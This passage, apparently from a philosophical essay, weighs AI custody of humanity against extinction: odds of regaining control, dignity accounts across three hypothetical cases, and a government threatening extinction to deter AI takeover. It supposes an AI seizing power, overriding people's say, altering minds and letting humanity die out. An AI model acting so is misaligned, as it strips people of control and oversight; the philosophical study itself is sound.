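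We wouldn't know which kind of keeper we had. Suppose we thought our chance of regaining control was equally likely to be 0.1 per cent per century or zero. Our overall chance of regaining it within 1,000 centuries would then be about 32 per cent, and it could never exceed 50 per cent, however long we waited. Each century in custody would be slight evidence that the chance was zero, and after 1,000 centuries without any change, we should be about 73 per cent confident of that. The keeper might also become better at staying in control. If the chance started at 0.1 per cent and the keeper halved it each century, our total chance of ever regaining control would be below 0.2 per cent.

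Custody could also end in extinction. Bales points out that people who care whether humanity survives currently make many important decisions, and that we would lose this safeguard if AI systems without that concern took over. If there were a 1 per cent chance each century that the AI would let humanity die out, and a 0.1 per cent chance that people would regain control, they would regain it before dying out only about one time in eleven.

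Even with a 63 per cent chance of eventual freedom, people could expect on the original figures to spend about 632 of the 1,000 centuries in custody and only 368 in freedom, because freedom would often come late. If each century in custody were worse than nothing, each century of freedom would have to be about 1.7 times as good as a century of custody was bad to make up for the time in custody. A longer period would improve the balance, because on these assumptions freedom would last once regained.

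Such sums measure how well people's lives go, not their dignity. A hundred thousand years is about 4,000 generations, and nothing the last generation regained would compensate the first. If we kept the earlier generations alive in misery so that their distant descendants could be free, we would be treating them merely as means. But if the earlier generations had lives worth living, they could reasonably want to go on anyway, and the hope of freedom would give them another reason.

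What people could regain also depends on what dignity is. If it is an inner worth, they never lost it, and liberation would only end the disrespect. If it is a legal rank, it could return in a day, as it did for some enslaved people at emancipation. If it consists of the skills of self-government, people might take a generation to relearn them. The stature Kateb attributes to the species might not return while a superior machine existed. In the altered-minds case, restoring blocked capacities would liberate the people whose capacities had been blocked. But if a lineage had been bred without those capacities, any rational descendants would be new people rather than liberated ones.

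### How the accounts apply to the three cases

The accounts identify different injuries in each case, and they say different things about extinction.

| Account of dignity | Guardian case | Reserve case | Altered-minds case | Bearing on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner worth | Dignity survives; the AI violates it if it treats adults as children | Dignity survives; the AI violates it if it could explain itself and won't | The AI violates dignity by altering people, and destroys it if it rests on a working capacity to reason | Killing everyone violates each person's dignity; freely chosen childlessness violates nobody's |
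| Equal rank | People remain one another's equals; the AI violates their rank by denying them any final say | People can uphold their rank among themselves; the AI violates it by ignoring their claims | The AI destroys the rank if it depends on recognition and nobody can still give it | Nobody is left to hold the rank; in custody people might keep or regain it |
| Capability account | Dignity survives; people's lives fall short mainly in political control | Dignity survives; people's lives fall short in many ways | The AI damages basic capabilities; dignity survives while people have a major one | Killing deprives the living of every capability; the account doesn't rank a deficient life against no life |
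| Self-respecting conduct | People can keep it; the AI frustrates those whose standards require self-government | People can keep it, but fear may make this hard | The AI destroys it in people who lose their standards; later generations never acquire any | Someone might prefer her own death to dishonour, but could not choose death for others |

None of the accounts shows that custody is worse than extinction in the guardian case, where people's lives may be long and enjoyable. The reserve case is less certain, because lives there might be good or dreadful depending on what the AI did to people. The altered-minds case is the only one where some versions of these accounts imply that nobody with dignity is left, and the other versions imply otherwise.

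### Threatening extinction to prevent custody

A government with weapons that could kill everyone might not want to use them, but might threaten to in the hope that the AI would leave people alone. If the threat worked, people would avoid both custody and extinction, so the threat might seem easy to justify.

But the threat would probably have to be sincere, since a superintelligence might be very good at spotting a bluff. In a 1978 essay on nuclear deterrence, the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because doing so may prevent the situation in which one would act on it. If he is right, a government could perhaps be justified in intending to destroy humanity if the AI seized power, even though acting on that intention would be wrong.

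Killing billions of people to keep them out of an AI's custody would be very hard to defend. If the AI planned to rule as the guardian does, those people would otherwise have lived comfortably under polite supervision. The government would have a better excuse if the AI had announced that it would alter everyone's mind, since many people might prefer to die first. But the government could not ask them all, and some would rather live and risk being altered.
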